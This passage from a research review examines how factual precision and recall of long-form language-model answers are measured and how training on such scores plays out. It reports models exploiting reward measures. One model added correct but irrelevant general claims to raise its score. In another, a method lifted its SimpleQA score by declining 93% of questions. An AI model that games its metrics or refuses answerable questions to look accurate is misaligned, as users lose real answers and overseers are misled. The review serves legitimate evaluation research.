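Suppose α and β are both 1, and a list has one fact rated 5 and 5, one rated 3 and 2, and one rated 2 and 2. Their importance scores are 2, 0.75 and 0.5. An answer that includes only the first fact has an ordinary recall of 33% but a weighted recall of 62%. Measuring recall against a list removes one fault of F1@K, because facts about immigration law would not raise the recall of an answer about Leon Wildes unless the list included them.

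Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) show in *LongRecall* that comparing words isn't enough to match an answer to the list. An answer may refer to the director Federico Fellini only as "Il Maestro", while a mention of Ingmar Bergman's son could wrongly count as a mention of Bergman. Giving a judge model both full texts in one prompt isn't reliable either, because the model sometimes matches parts of the reference text to themselves or overlooks details.

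LongRecall splits a reference answer and the model's answer into facts, then compares each reference fact with only a few candidates from the model's answer. It first tries candidates that share words with the reference fact, and a language model checks whether one of them, or several together, imply it. If none do, LongRecall finds candidates with a similar meaning and repeats the check. This improves the matching, but LongRecall relies on a supplied reference answer to define what a good answer should contain.

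### Whether models do better on precision than on recall

Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. They tested six models on FActScore's 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a set of requests that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. They calculate precision over all claims, so it appears in the table as the true rate. Each cell gives the true rate, then ordinary recall.

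| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0%, 5.0% | 35.9%, 30.3% | 22.7%, 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0%, 9.9% | 34.4%, 31.8% | 27.7%, 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3%, 3.0% | 36.5%, 34.7% | 20.1%, 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9%, 4.8% | 35.5%, 37.9% | 20.7%, 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3%, 9.1% | 38.6%, 42.6% | 33.4%, 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1%, 10.9% | 28.6%, 44.4% | 24.5%, 8.3% |

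The conclusion holds for every model on biographies and LongForm. On LongFact, however, recall is higher than the true rate for Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and slightly higher on average across the six models (37% versus 35%).

The gap between the two figures depends partly on how much evidence the program collects. More documents would support more of a model's claims and raise the true rate. They would also add facts to the list, which could lower recall. LongFact had the shortest lists, averaging 7.4 facts, and the models wrote four to eight claims per listed fact, compared with about three on biographies. Gemini wrote the most claims per fact on LongFact, and its recall exceeded its true rate by the widest margin. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that models are generally better at being right than at being complete.

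The instructions for extracting facts may also make recall look too low. The model is told to extract facts that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. A biography could reasonably leave out many such details, so a recall of 3% to 11% doesn't mean that the biographies omitted nine-tenths of what a reader would expect. Jafari and colleagues did find that models covered the few most important facts better than the whole list.

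### Why the same biographies score 8% and 90%

The true rates on biographies are surprisingly low. The table compares them with other results for the same 183 people.

| Model | Evidence for each claim | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One set of Wikipedia text per person | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | One set of Wikipedia text per person | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A web search for the claim | 25.9% |
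| DeepSeek-V3 | A web search for the claim | 39.8% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | Wikipedia, with human checkers | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia, then a web search for the claim | 90.5% to 94.5% |

Jafari and colleagues reported the results with one set of text per person, and Chen and colleagues reported those with only a web search. Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT, and Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on biographies of different lengths. All four studies divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked, so the difference doesn't come from how they define the ratio.

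The evidence used to check claims explains a good part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored more than three times as high with a web search for each claim as with one set of text per person. Amatya and colleagues' result suggests a gap of about this size. If Wikipedia passages supported two-fifths of the claims that web search did, Llama's 25.9% would fall to about 10%, close to the 8.0% that Jafari and colleagues report.

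The evidence used to check the biographies probably left out much of what Wikipedia contains. The program extracted only 11.4 facts per person on average, although many Wikipedia biographies contain far more, and the models wrote about 29 to 38 claims per biography. If each fact could support only one claim, the share of claims judged true could not exceed about 30% to 40%, even for a model that made no mistakes. This limit is only approximate, because the judge read the documents instead of the list of facts, and one fact can support several claims. Human checkers with access to Wikipedia confirmed 58% of the claims by ChatGPT, an older model, so gaps in Wikipedia itself are unlikely to explain scores of 6% to 14%.

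Checking each claim with a web search would raise GPT-4o-mini's score from 13% to about 43% if it rose in the same proportion as Llama's. That would explain roughly 30 of the 77 points between GPT-4o-mini's score and GPT-4o's lowest score. The rest must come from differences between the two models and other differences in the checks. GPT-4o is the larger model and probably contains more information about these people. Zhao and colleagues also give each claim two chances to pass, and they split text the way FActScore does, which can count one easy fact several times. None of these studies reports scores for both models under both checks, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

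### Training models on one measure or on both

Training tests these measures in practice, because a model that learns to raise a score will also learn to exploit whatever the score fails to measure. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with two kinds of score.

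One score used a checklist of facts for each question. To make it, the researchers sampled eight answers from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. A new answer earned credit for including these facts and lost credit for contradicting them. The other score was the average of a small model's estimates of how likely each claim was to be true. The table gives results on LongFact and on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages. Recall uses K = 64 for LongFact and K = 32 for LongWiki.

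| Training score | LongWiki true rate | LongWiki recall | LongFact true rate | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Truth estimates only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% |

Training on truth estimates alone raised the true rate on LongWiki by 29 points but cut recall by about the same amount, and F1@32 fell from 0.51 to 0.42. On LongFact, another model rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's only 37% of the time. Someone who looked only at the true rate would see a large improvement and miss the drop in recall.

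Li and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between precision and recall, but recall on LongFact didn't fall below its starting level. Combining the scores also improved both measures on both sets of questions. A trade-off may arise mainly when a model has too few reliable facts about a subject to replace doubtful claims with better ones.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a score that had up to three parts: the true rate, the number of supported claims, and whether a judge model preferred the answer to the original model's. The results below are averages over six sets of prompts. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer.

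| Training score | True rate | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| True rate | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| True rate and number of claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| True rate and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding only the true rate did not make these answers less detailed, as supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One reason may be that the score was S / (T + 1) instead of S / T. Amatya and colleagues note that this favors longer answers even when the true rate stays the same. For example, one correct claim scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91. By contrast, under Li and colleagues' truth estimates, a single claim could get full marks if the small model rated it as certain.

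Rewarding the number of supported claims as well as the true rate produced the highest true rate and more supported claims than rewarding the true rate alone, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. A high true rate and many correct claims therefore don't guarantee a good answer.

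These gains may be hard to reproduce. When Amatya and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' training, the true rate rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, and the answers contained fewer supported claims. But Amatya and colleagues ran only about a tenth of the original training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so their result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' finding.

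Their other tests show that a single ratio can mislead. FAITH, a method that trains models on short-answer questions, reduced the average biography from 274 words to three. These answers had the highest true rate of any model on biographies, 37.4%, but contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims each. A ratio can also mislead on short-answer benchmarks. With the released model for another method, KnowRL, the SimpleQA score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the score excluded questions that the model declined to answer. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

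### Figures to report together

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside the number of claims, the share of requests the model declined, and a score that excludes irrelevant claims. A report also needs to separate refuted claims from unverifiable ones and state what evidence was used to check them, since both choices can change a score by more than the difference between two models. LLMpedia already provides several of these figures.

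| Figure | Why it matters | LLMpedia's random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, refuted and unverifiable claims | Readers can calculate both precision and the true rate | 68.4%, 1.2% and 30.5% |
| Evidence coverage, with the source named | Shows which subjects the score leaves out | Wikipedia has pages for 56.7% of subjects |
| Number of claims per text | Reveals high scores based on very short answers | At most ten checked per article |
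| Recall, with the list of expected facts | Shows what the text omits | Not measured |

Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that an article can have high precision and still be incomplete. They could measure recall fairly easily, because their program has already fetched Wikipedia pages for the 567 subjects in the random sample that have one. A language model could list the facts on each page, and a program like LongRecall could check how many of them appear in GPT-5-mini's article.

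Recall might also help in judging whether the unverifiable claims are true. Suppose a village's page gives its district, its population and the year its church was built. If GPT-5-mini's article has all three right and adds twenty claims that the page doesn't mention, the model evidently knows something about the village, and some of the additions are probably true. If the article misses or contradicts those facts, the additions are more likely to be inventions. Comparing recall at hop 3 and hop 6 would therefore help show whether the model knows less about distant subjects or Wikipedia covers them in less detail.
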